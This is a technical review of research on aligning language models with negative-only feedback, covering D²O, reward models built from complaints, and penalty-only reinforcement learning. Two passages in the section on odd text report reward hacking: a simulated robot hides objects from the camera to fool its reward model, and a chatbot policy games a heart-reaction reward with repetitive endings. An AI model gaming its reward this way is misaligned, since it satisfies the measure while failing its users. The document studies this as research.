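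Two people also rated answers from Alpaca, D²O and DPO on the full dataset. They scored 200 answers from each model for harmlessness and helpfulness on scales from 1 to 3, without knowing which model had written each answer. D²O did best on harmlessness and about as well as DPO on helpfulness. The raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 out of a possible 1. Both were college students, and Duan and colleagues warn that two raters with similar backgrounds can't represent a wide range of views.

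All these helpfulness tests used prompts from a safety dataset, so the scores depend heavily on how considerately the model replies to dubious requests. They are little evidence of how well it writes code or explains a tax form after training.

### Two smaller models

The appendix reports the same experiment on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and on Phi-3-mini, which was already much safer than Alpaca before this training.

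| Method | Qwen2: harmfulness | Qwen2: helpfulness | Phi-3: harmfulness | Phi-3: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.61 | −1.18 | −14.93 | −4.02 |
| DPO on human pairs | 4.30 | −1.70 | −14.64 | −5.10 |
| Fine-tuning on self-generated responses | −0.71 | −2.50 | −15.50 | −0.80 |
| D²O | −3.81 | −1.47 | −15.13 | −2.16 |

On Qwen2, D²O reduced harmfulness by 9.4 points, while DPO on human pairs reduced it by only 1.3. Phi-3 had little room for improvement, and plain fine-tuning on self-generated responses beat D²O on both measures and had a slightly higher win rate, 6.5% against 4.9%. This fine-tuning used no human labels, good or bad, so the negative labels had no detectable benefit on these measures for the strongest of the three models.

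### Taking the method apart

The ablations on Alpaca remove one component at a time, and the most revealing ones concern the self-generated responses. The researchers sampled these responses with added instructions in the prompt, including moral instructions modelled on work by Ganguli and colleagues about whether models can correct their own moral failings when asked.

| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
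|---|---|---|---|
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82% |
| No fresh samples during training | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.80% |
| Ordinary DPO on the same responses | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40% |
| No self-generated responses | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.32% |
| No instructions when sampling | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.81% |
| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |

The NPO-like version, which omits self-generated responses, reduced harmfulness only to −0.91. This shows that lowering the probability of bad responses has some value by itself, although this version was also the least helpful in the table.

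With self-generated responses but no instructions, harmfulness was 1.09, hardly better than the original model. Using these responses gave worse results than using none. Alpaca often answers a harmful question harmfully, so training probably made some harmful answers more likely and similar ones less likely, and these effects largely cancelled out. The gradient also suggests this, because uninstructed samples keep the policy close to the model that generated them, which here was the model that needed correcting.

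Removing the instructions therefore loses 5.36 of the 5.63 points by which D²O improved on Alpaca. But fine-tuning on the instructed responses alone reached only −1.44, and training on bad responses alone reached −0.91. Using both reached −4.27, so on Alpaca the two kinds of data complement each other.

The comparison with fine-tuning isn't quite fair, because fine-tuning used a learning rate 100 times as high and three passes over the data. This may be why fine-tuning on self-generated responses lowered Alpaca's MMLU score to 27, close to guessing. A lower learning rate or fewer passes might have preserved more knowledge, and could have made the model either more or less harmful.

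Sampling fresh responses during training made almost no difference to D²O, whereas online DPO produced large gains elsewhere. But D²O hardly used fresh samples, since the run lasted only about 440 steps with batches of 32 prompts, and sampling began after step 200 and then became less frequent. Harmfulness fell by 4.9 points in the first quarter of training, before fresh sampling began. Nearly all the improvement came from responses the researchers had generated in advance.

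Increasing the number of self-generated responses, $K$, mostly helped, with results peaking at $K = 9$. With $K = 1$, the model was already less harmful than one trained with DPO on the same human pairs, but noticeably less helpful. More samples make the average less noisy, which also fits the smoother training curves that Duan and colleagues report. If the samples are independent, averaging eleven of them cuts its random variation by a factor of about 3.3. Generating and processing more samples takes more computation, which the paper lists among its limitations.

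Comparing D²O with ordinary DPO on the same responses helps separate the effect of comparing distributions from the effect of the data. Ordinary DPO scored −2.97 for harmfulness, and Duan and colleagues credit the 1.30-point difference to D²O's loss. However, an appendix tests a version that computes a separate DPO loss for each self-generated response and averages the losses. With $\alpha = \beta$, this version is mathematically the same as ordinary DPO on the same pairs, yet it scored −3.39, with a win rate of 58.72%. If it used the main settings, about a third of the harmfulness gap between ordinary DPO and D²O, and two thirds of the win-rate gap, must come from other details of training, such as the number of passes over the data.

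The averaging inside the logistic function would then improve the harmfulness score by about 0.9 points and the win rate by 3 points. These gains are modest, and the tables don't report variation between runs. The appendix also gives the same three scores for this version and for an unrelated one that updates both reference models, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

### Are the instructions a hidden positive signal?

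A person who tells the model to answer harmlessly and then trains it on its responses has described good behaviour as well as bad. Nobody has labelled a response as good, but the instruction determines which responses the model learns to give. The loss, as written, trains the policy to give those responses to the plain prompt, without the instruction. This technique, called *context distillation*, works without any bad examples.

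Duan and colleagues reply that the bad responses are the only human labels in training. They use no external reward model to rank the self-generated responses and no stronger model to write them. They say the instructions make the samples more varied and less harmful at the start, and that anything good in the samples comes from abilities the model already had. They also list the dependence on instructions as a limitation, since a 7-billion-parameter model has limited ability to follow them.

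The reply is correct about the labels, so D²O counts as negative-only supervision. But it doesn't show that a model can learn from bad examples with no other training data. Training on bad examples and uninstructed samples barely changed Alpaca, and training on bad examples alone gave less than half the full improvement.

The need for instructions is a minor drawback for a developer, because writing a few sentences takes far less work than collecting thousands of good responses. Yao and colleagues similarly needed only one written refusal. A more important restriction is that the model must already be able to do what the instructions ask. Alpaca can decline to help a thief when reminded to be considerate, but a reminder to be correct won't give a model the proof it failed to find. The method should therefore work less well for wrong answers than for harmful ones.

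The paper doesn't include an experiment that keeps the instructed responses but replaces the labelled bad ones with Alpaca's own uninstructed answers, which would help show how much the human labels matter. If the results were about as good, the method would mainly be teaching the model to act as if it always had the instructions, and the labels would add little. The Phi-3 result makes this plausible. The closest comparison in the paper is DPO on a wholly synthetic dataset annotated by GPT-3.5, which only reached a harmfulness of −0.73, but that dataset also had different good responses.

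### No comparison with PPO

None of the ten baselines in the main table is PPO or any other form of RLHF. Duan and colleagues describe RLHF as unstable and expensive, and compare D²O only with methods that train on fixed responses. PPO beat offline DPO in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, so we can't infer from D²O's lead over DPO how it would compare with a well-tuned reinforcement learning run.

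The evidence also depends heavily on scores from trained models. The models that scored harmfulness and helpfulness were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that supplied the bad responses, so a policy could learn the same labelling patterns as the models scoring it. Duan and colleagues added two general reward models trained on other data. D²O scored highest on one, with −1.37 against −1.49 for DPO on the full dataset. On the other, it scored 2.24, just below DPO on the full dataset (2.25) and DPO on synthetic data (2.28). On these broader measures, D²O is competitive with training that uses far more data, but not clearly better.

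Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced harmfulness further, to −6.22, but also lowered the first general score from −1.37 to −1.54. The researchers kept 0.1 because it gave the better general score. A harmfulness score therefore depends on how much quality the researchers chose to give up, as well as on the merit of the method.

The loss compares the policy with a distribution of bad responses, but it does not produce a separate model that could score new responses. Duan and colleagues leave this for future work: "we plan to extend our method to explicit reward modelling and RLHF".

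## Could a reward model be trained from negative labels?

Duan and colleagues did not describe how they would extend D²O to explicit reward modelling, and a short search of papers published since 2024 found no direct attempt. The closest title, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), concerns rewards from a verifier rather than rewards learned from people's labels. A plausible loss is still easy to write down, and related experiments give some idea of how well it would work and where it would fail.

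### Why bad examples need something to compare with

A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses, and a bad response on its own doesn't form a pair. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the main alternative, a classifier that trains on responses marked good or bad and gives each a score between 0 and 1. For a bad response with score $p$, the loss is $-\log(1-p)$. If every label is bad, the classifier can reach zero loss by scoring everything 0, but the policy then can't learn from it because all responses get the same reward.

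*Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning* (2024) lacked bad examples, so it generated five categories of them from its good ones. Spoiling a good answer takes less skill than repairing a bad one. A developer who has only examples labelled bad has to use unlabelled text in place of good examples, and the model's own responses are the obvious source.

### An explicit reward for D²O

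D²O already contrasts each bad response $y_b$ with $K$ self-generated responses. Putting a separate reward model's scores in place of the implicit rewards gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_\phi(x,y_i) - r_\phi(x,y_b)\right)\right].$$

This loss and the calculations based on it are this reference's own, not Duan and colleagues'.

With $K = 1$, it is the ordinary reward-model loss with a self-generated response as the chosen one. For a given prompt, let $q(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ among the self-generated responses and $\mu(y)$ its probability among the labelled bad ones. Suppose a training pair contains responses $A$ and $B$. The chance that $A$ was the self-generated one and $B$ the bad one is proportional to $q(A)\mu(B)$, and the chance of the reverse is proportional to $q(B)\mu(A)$. Therefore

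$$P(A \text{ self-generated}) = \frac{q(A)\mu(B)}{q(A)\mu(B) + q(B)\mu(A)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{q(A)}{\mu(A)} - \log\frac{q(B)}{\mu(B)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

Bradley–Terry only approximates how people choose, but it holds exactly here because the preferred response in each pair is the one sampled from the model, not one a person picked. The reward measures how much more common a response is in the model's own output than among the bad examples. It measures quality only if the two sets differ mainly in quality.

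A larger $K$ helped D²O, but it could harm an explicit reward model. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 10% of self-generated responses and in no bad ones. With $K = 11$, about 69% of the groups of self-generated responses contain the phrase at least once, compared with 10% when $K = 1$. If the reward model gives the phrase a huge score, the loss on all those groups falls close to zero, even if the model has learned nothing about the other responses. An implicit reward can't grow this way, because no response's probability can exceed one.

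### What hidden bad responses do to the scores

Some self-generated responses are bad too. If a share $\rho$ of them comes from the same distribution $\mu$ as the labelled examples and the rest from a distribution $g$ of good responses, then $q = \rho\mu + (1-\rho)g$, and

$$\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)} = \rho + (1-\rho)\,\frac{g(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

The right-hand side rises with $g/\mu$ for any $\rho$ below 1, so the ranking is the same as with clean data. But no score can fall below $\log \rho$, so the scores bunch together, especially at the bottom. In the following example, each type of response is broad enough to include both good and bad responses.

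| Type of response | Share of good, $g$ | Share of bad, $\mu$ | Score, $\rho = 0$ | Score, $\rho = 0.5$ | Score, $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful advice | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.48 | 1.87 | 0.74 |
| Vague reply | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Careless hint | 0.08 | 0.30 | −1.32 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| Explicit instructions | 0.02 | 0.50 | −3.22 | −0.65 | −0.10 |

The gap between the top and bottom scores shrinks from 5.7 to 2.5 and then to 0.8. At $\rho = 0.9$, the scores for careless hints and explicit instructions differ by only about 0.02, so a real reward model could easily get their order wrong.

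Suppose the reference model also wrote the self-generated responses and $\beta = 1$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the optimal policy reduces explicit instructions from 26% of responses to 5%. At $\rho = 0.9$, it reduces them only from 45% to 38%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would raise careful advice to more than 99% even at $\rho = 0.9$, but it would also multiply the effect of every scoring error by ten.

The same problem may explain why uninstructed samples hardly helped D²O on Alpaca. Instructions should lower $\rho$, though they can also add stock phrases for the reward model to recognise.

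### Correcting for the hidden share

If the developer knows $\rho$, a correction is available from *positive-unlabelled learning*, which trains a classifier on examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, used it to train rewards for simulated robots from successful demonstrations and the robots' own unlabelled attempts. They also derive the reverse formula, for negative and unlabelled data, and suggest combining the two when a developer can collect definite failures. For a classifier $p(y)$ that estimates the probability of a response being good, the negative-and-unlabelled version of the loss is

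$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(y)\big] - \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[-\log p(y)\big] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[-\log(1-p(y))\big].$$

The first term treats all self-generated responses as good. The second removes the expected contribution of the hidden bad ones, and the third penalises high scores for the labelled bad ones. The minimum is at $p(y) = (1-\rho)\,g(y)/q(y)$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the four types in the table get probabilities of 0.92, 0.67, 0.21 and 0.04, which are no longer compressed.

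If the reference model wrote the self-generated responses, using $\beta \log p(y)$ as the reward makes the KL-regularised optimum exactly $g$. At this optimum, explicit instructions fall to 2% of responses and careful advice rises to 60%. The correction can go no further because $g$ contains the model's own good responses in their existing proportions, so the filtering ceiling on negative labels applies here too.

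A flexible network can make the second term fall without limit by moving its estimate for the labelled bad responses toward zero. Xu and Denil adopt a fix that Kiryo and colleagues published in 2017. The first two terms together estimate a loss on good responses. That loss can't be negative, so training stops pushing the sum of the two terms down once it is more than a small margin below zero.

Finding $\rho$ is the harder problem. Xu and Denil point out that the share of successes among a robot's attempts should rise as it improves, but they kept $\rho$ fixed and chose its value by searching. The classifier labeled almost everything a failure when $\rho$ was low and a success when it was high. The best value was 0.5, which *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also used throughout.

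A developer with only complaints can't easily run this search, because finding the best setting requires a trusted measure of success. In the example, assuming $\rho = 0.3$ when the truth is 0.5 would give explicit instructions a 42% chance of being good. People could check 400 self-generated responses to estimate $\rho$ to within about five percentage points. But every response that passes would be a positive label, so the supervision would no longer be negative-only.

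Duan and colleagues rule out applying positive-unlabelled learning directly to alignment, partly because developers have no rule for recognising good responses and alignment concerns generation rather than classification. Both objections are weak against training a reward model, because scoring responses is close to classification and the correction requires only the share of bad responses, not a way to recognise individual good ones.

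The best evidence from language models comes from the reverse problem, learning from positive labels alone. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on simulated signs of approval, such as a user copying an answer. They simulated these by taking fully labelled datasets, revealing the labels of some good responses and hiding all the others. On PKU-SafeRLHF, treating every unlabelled response as bad gave an $R^2$ of 0.55, where 1 would mean perfect prediction of the true labels. The standard correction with the limit at zero gave 0.65. Their own method, which also estimates how likely each response is to attract feedback, gave 0.79.

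The better reward model also produced a safer policy. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93 on the HarmBench safety test, compared with 0.84 when the reward model had treated unlabelled responses as bad.

These results are encouraging because, with two classes, learning from complaints is mathematically the same problem with "good" and "bad" swapped. Their main network was already a reward model, which could have supplied knowledge of human preferences, but the method also worked with ordinary Qwen3 and Llama 2 models ($R^2$ of 0.69 to 0.81, against 0.42 to 0.61 without the correction). Negative labels could be tested directly with a small change to the simulation, revealing some of the bad labels instead of the good ones. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) also uses positive-unlabelled learning, to fit language models to individual users, but it too starts from positive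 examples.

### When complaints are a biased sample

All the formulas so far assume that the labelled bad responses are a random sample of the model's own errors. User complaints rarely are, because people notice when code crashes but may never find out that a date was wrong.

If people in the example with $\rho = 0.5$ report careless hints only a tenth as often as other bad responses, careless hints make up 4% of the labelled examples instead of 30%. Their score rises from −0.46 to 1.53, almost level with careful advice at 1.56 and far above vague replies at 0.09. Biased reporting therefore changes the ranking, which contamination did not, and collecting more complaints with the same bias won't correct it.

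In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 17% contained negative feedback and only 1% positive. Some of the complaints were about correct refusals of dangerous requests, so they had the language model look for these cases and corrected about 572 labels in a final dataset of 186,000.

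Without those corrections, the 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy at preferring a correct refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The model had apparently learned to give refusals low scores in general. A developer who trained on complaints alone would have no approved refusals to counter this tendency.

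*WildReward* is the closest of these projects to a reward model built from complaints, but it also learned from positive feedback. Peng and colleagues sorted the feedback into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained the model to predict the probability that a response would exceed each level. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hard part of the RM-Bench test, compared with 62.8% for the best of the conventional reward models, though it trailed most of them on the older RewardBench. With only the two negative levels, rejection and error correction, the same method could learn which complaints were more serious, but it would give every response a zero probability of rising above those two levels.

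The closest test of the D²O idea on real complaints uses no reward model. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO with the response that annoyed a user as the rejected one and a fresh sample from the policy as the chosen one. To generate that sample, they showed the policy the user's complaint and told it to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 11,000 such cases, after a warm start on 491 pairs in which a second attempt had satisfied the user.

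| Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.66 | 37.69% |
| After the warm start | 49.11 | 42.67% |
| Two rounds with real complaints (DRIFT) | 51.69 | 46.64% |
| Two rounds with self-generated rejected responses | 46.17 | 35.76% |

The last row comes close to the experiment missing from the D²O paper. Both methods sampled chosen responses with the complaint and an instruction to improve, but the one in the last row replaced the real bad response with one the policy wrote before seeing the complaint. The large difference between their results suggests that the labelled bad responses contribute something.

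ChatGPT wrote the rejected responses and Qwen wrote the chosen ones, so the benefit of training on these pairs might come partly from the contrast between the two models' styles. A reward model could get a low loss on them just by detecting which responses ChatGPT wrote. Using ChatGPT responses that drew no complaint as a control would help separate the effect of style from the effect of the complaints. The warm start, which also contained good replies, accounts for more than half of the AlpacaEval gain.

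### Odd text and a moving target

Training a policy against a learned reward also exposes reward errors that are rare in the original data. If the model occasionally writes a response that never appears among the bad examples, the ratio $q/\mu$ is very large, whatever the response's quality. For text in neither set, the ratio is undefined, so the score depends on how the network happens to generalise.

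Xu and Denil show that a policy can exploit such scores. In a task that required stacking two blocks, their simulated robot learned to hide the objects from the camera because the reward model overrated the resulting image. They trained a second classifier to recognise situations like those in the reward model's training data, and set the reward to zero everywhere else. In a lifting task, this worked about as well as training on the true reward. The method relies on rewards never being negative. Log-ratios are often negative, so for a language model, unfamiliar text would have to receive a low score by default rather than zero.

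Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw similar exploitation in a chatbot, which they describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. At Meta, they trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart reaction, and labelled every response without one as 0. Users react to only about 0.1% of messages. In a live test, the policy that put the most weight on this reward got 28% more hearts than the baseline. But optimising the reward too hard led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness and safety scores also fell. The reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, and filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward.

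The same reward model was much more reliable as a measuring tool. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions from users. A model that predicts complaints might likewise be most useful at first for comparing versions before release, since those versions wouldn't have been optimised against it.

As the policy improves, the self-generated responses used to train the reward model go out of date. Replacing them with fresh ones can make matters worse if there are no new labels. Suppose a harmless closing phrase appears in 10% of the model's responses and 5% of the bad examples. The reward model gives the phrase a small bonus of 0.75. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy uses the phrase 33% of the time. If the developer then retrains the reward model on the new policy's responses and keeps the old bad examples,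 the phrase looks much more typical of good responses. The phrase appears in 91% of responses in the second round and 99.97% in the third, even with a KL penalty towards the original model.

Methods that imitate demonstrations don't have this problem, because they treat the policy's responses as the worse ones and so penalise any habit it overuses. Here the policy's responses are the preferred ones, so its habits earn more reward. Labelling new bad responses from the current policy would stop this feedback loop, since the phrase would then be about as common in the bad responses as in the preferred ones. A simpler precaution is to keep the original self-generated responses in the reward model's training data.

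### A cost model for harm

Negative labels may be more useful for training a model of harm alone, with another model to judge helpfulness. This division already exists in *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, in which a *cost model* scores how harmful each response is. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) restates it, the loss for a pair in which $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$ is

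$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_1) - c(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 c(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 c(y_2)\big),$$

where $c$ is the cost and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the pair. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

The cost model can't train on unsafe labels alone. Without the pairs and the safe labels, the loss is just $-\log\sigma(c(y))$, which the model can minimise by giving every response an enormous cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) treats each safety label as a comparison with a reference response $y_0$. Self-generated responses could replace $y_0$ and supply the missing comparison. But zero would then no longer mark the boundary between safe and unsafe, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a comparison. The corrected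 classifier keeps a meaningful boundary at $p = 0.5$, as long as $\rho$ is right.

Safe RLHF trains the policy to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. It combines the helpfulness reward $r$ and the harm cost $c$ as roughly $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$, and adjusts $\lambda$ according to the average cost of recent responses. A response with reward 2 and cost 1 scores 0.5 when $\lambda = 1$ but −0.4 when $\lambda = 4$. If the cost model were trained on bad and unlabelled responses, the harm labels could all be negative. The system would still need ordinary preferences to train the helpfulness model, which would rank the harmless responses that negative labels don't distinguish.

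*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the pairwise term forces the cost model to rate one of two harmless responses as more costly. It gives examples of safe responses that the original cost model classed as unsafe. The forced ranking didn't necessarily cause these errors, because costs of −3 and −1 would rank two responses and still mark both as safe. The objection applies more strongly to a reward based on $q/\mu$, which has no boundary between safe and unsafe and ranks harmless responses by how little they resemble the bad examples.

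### Does a distributional goal need a different reward?

Duan and colleagues also suggest applying distributional preference learning to RLHF. RLHF already does much of this, because it maximises an average reward over the policy's responses, just as D²O scores a distribution by an average. Learning the reward from sets of responses changes the scores but not the policy's objective.

Korbak and colleagues had already interpreted RLHF as matching a target distribution, $\pi^*$. In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues go further and treat preference pairs as evidence about a target language model. They criticise the standard objective for encouraging degenerate, deterministic policies and propose three alternatives, with proofs that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. They report that their methods match or beat RLHF and DPO. Their criticism applies most clearly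 when $\beta$ is very small or the learned rewards grow without limit. With finite rewards and a fixed positive $\beta$, the exact optimum gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference model can produce. Their methods also need pairs, so a developer who has only responses labelled bad would still have to find a preferred response to pair with each one.

Targets for proportions or diversity need more than a fixed score for each response. Suppose half of a model's stories about doctors should feature a woman. The right reward for a story depends on the share of the policy's current stories that feature one. If the penalty is the squared distance from 50%, a story featuring a woman should get a reward of 0.6 when the share is 20%, 0 when it is 50%, and −0.4 when it is 70%. Safe RLHF's $\lambda$ similarly adjusts the weight on cost according to the policy's average cost.

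Distributional control instead fixes the target distribution in advance. Duan and colleagues, citing Go and colleagues (2023), describe the target as an energy-based model, which gives texts relative weights that need not add up to one. Training then minimises the reversed KL divergence, from the target to the policy, which discourages the policy from leaving out texts the target includes.

Negative labels on single responses can't specify how often something should appear across many responses. If users complain that the doctors in a model's stories are nearly always men, marking each of those stories as bad would teach the model to stop writing about male doctors. To correct the balance, people would have to judge whole batches of stories, and the reward model would have to score batches too.

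## Reinforcement learning that only penalises

A reward model trained on complaints would still score some responses above average, and PPO or GRPO would then make those responses more likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed the part of the update that reinforces high-scoring responses. They trained language models on mathematics problems, checked the answers automatically, and updated the policy using only the wrong ones. The resulting model was almost as accurate as one trained with PPO.

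The update uses only penalties, but the supervision is not negative-only because the check also identifies right answers. The method still shows how much reinforcement learning can achieve when no step directly raises the probability of a good response.

### Training on wrong answers alone

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. *Negative sample reinforcement* updated the model using only the wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, while *positive sample reinforcement* used only the right answers, each with a reward of +1. Neither version had a KL penalty, because both did better without one.

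Zhu and colleagues report *Pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 tends to fall when training narrows the range of solutions the model tries.

| Method | MATH: Pass@1 | MATH: Pass@8 | MATH: Pass@256 | AIME 2025: Pass@1 | AIME 2025: Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
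| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

Training with penalties alone raised Pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, compared with 13.4 for PPO. It did not change Pass@256, so the model was right more often on the first attempt but did not solve more problems within 256 attempts. Training on right answers alone lowered Pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME differences are less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 50.0 and 53.3 is a single problem.

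The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B without its optional "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Penalties raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the original model reached with thinking switched on. GRPO reached 93.9%, while training on right answers alone brought no improvement. The penalties seem to have brought out an ability the model already had.

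Gradient ascent on a fixed list of bad responses often makes a model collapse, so these models surprisingly did not collapse even without a KL penalty. This is probably mainly because the wrong answers were sampled from the policy itself. A fixed list can contain a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.001, and gradient ascent pushes that token's logit down by 0.999 every time it appears. A model that samples its own answers produces the same token once in a thousand tries, so the average push is only about 0.001, and it shrinks further as the mistake becomes rarer.

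### Two objectives that differ by a constant

Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones look like different goals, but they are the same. For one problem, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{positive}} = -P_\theta(\text{right}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{negative}} = P_\theta(\text{wrong}).$$

Every answer is either right or wrong, so the two probabilities add up to one and

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{negative}} = 1 - P_\theta(\text{right}) = 1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{positive}}.$$

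The losses differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient and the same minimiser. In REINFORCE, this is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of 1, which turns rewards of 1 and 0 into 0 and −1. A baseline changes the noise in the updates but not their average.

The noise strongly affects individual updates. Suppose a problem has two right answers, A and B, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and one wrong answer, C, with probability 0.5. Each answer has its own logit, and the step size is 1.

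| | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average push on the logit, either method | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Probability after rewarding one sample of A | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Probability after rewarding one sample of B | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Probability after penalising one sample of C | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

If answers A and B are right and C is wrong, rewarding A lowers B's logit even though B is also right, while penalising C raises the logits of both A and B. Averaged over all the samples the model might draw, the push on each logit is the same whether training rewards only right answers or penalises only wrong ones. But a real update uses only a few samples, so the push varies from one update to the next. For one sampled answer, the push on B's logit has a standard deviation of 0.36 when only right answers are rewarded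 and 0.10 when only wrong answers are penalised.

### Why the measured results differ

With enough samples per step and a small enough step size, the two methods should train the same model. The measured gap must therefore come from real training not meeting these conditions.

Finite sampling is probably the most important factor. Suppose the model has learned to avoid the wrong answer C and gives the right answers A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Every answer is now right, so the average update is zero under both methods. But positive-only training still rewards whichever answer it samples. A run of As makes A more likely to be sampled again, and the policy can drift until it almost never writes B. Penalty-only training stops updating the model because there are no wrong answers to penalise.

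GRPO also stops learning at this point, because it subtracts the group's average reward and so gives every answer in an all-correct group an advantage of zero. Zhu and colleagues turned off this kind of normalisation for their two one-sided methods, where the rewards are all equal and subtracting the average would have left no signal. Their measurements fit the drift explanation. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, fell quickly under positive-only training but stayed close to the original model's under penalty-only training.

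Repeated updates on the same batch are another possible cause. The training code multiplies each token's reward by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, as PPO does. This ratio also scales the gradient, so the effect of a reward grows as a token becomes more likely, and the effect of a penalty shrinks as a token becomes less likely.

Clipping adds to the imbalance. With the usual limit of 20%, clipping stops the penalty on a token that starts at a probability of 0.9 once that probability falls to 0.72, but it never limits the reward, because a 20% increase would take the probability to 1.08, above the maximum of 1.

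Answer length can also break the equality. The published loss divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, $T$. If the code does the same, even the average updates differ, because positive-only training has a term that penalty-only training lacks. This term raises the average of $1/T$, which favours short answers.

No experiment separates these causes. But Zhu and colleagues did test a mixture that keeps the penalties at full strength and multiplies the rewards for right answers by $\lambda = 0.1$. The quantity it maximises is

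$$\lambda P_\theta(\text{right}) - P_\theta(\text{wrong}) = (1+\lambda)\,P_\theta(\text{right}) - 1,$$

so it too has the same optimum. On MATH, it matched PPO's Pass@1 of 76.6 and had a Pass@256 of 96.7, keeping almost all of the variety that penalties preserve.

### Where penalties alone fall short

Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps of penalty-only training, but not with the weighted mixture. They suggest that long runs may need some reward for right answers, and that penalties could serve as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer also has to notice the decline in time, which is easy with an automatic check, but a file of complaints doesn't provide one.

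The experiments also concentrated on Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the result holds when a model is bad at the task in *Mirage or Method?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and masked out either the right or the wrong answers. They used mathematics problems and SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles on which both models scored below 2% before training.

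| Training signal | Qwen: MATH500 | Qwen: SynLogic | Llama: MATH500 | Llama: SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Right and wrong answers | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Right answers only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |

On the puzzles, penalties did not improve the models, while rewards for right answers achieved more than half of the full gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that penalty-only training works when the model is already good at the kind of task, which they measure with Pass@k. One of their results doesn't quite fit this conclusion, because Llama, which they class as weak at mathematics, gained slightly more from penalties than from rewards on MATH500.

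The share of right answers may explain more. If all answers have gradients of about the same size, the noise in an update grows with the square root of the share of samples that contribute to it. When 1.5% of answers are right, penalty-only training uses the other 98.5%, and its noise is about eight times that of positive-only training for the same average update. Ruling out one of a thousand wrong guesses also reveals very little about the right one. When 63% are right, as with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, penalty-only training is less noisy than positive-only training.

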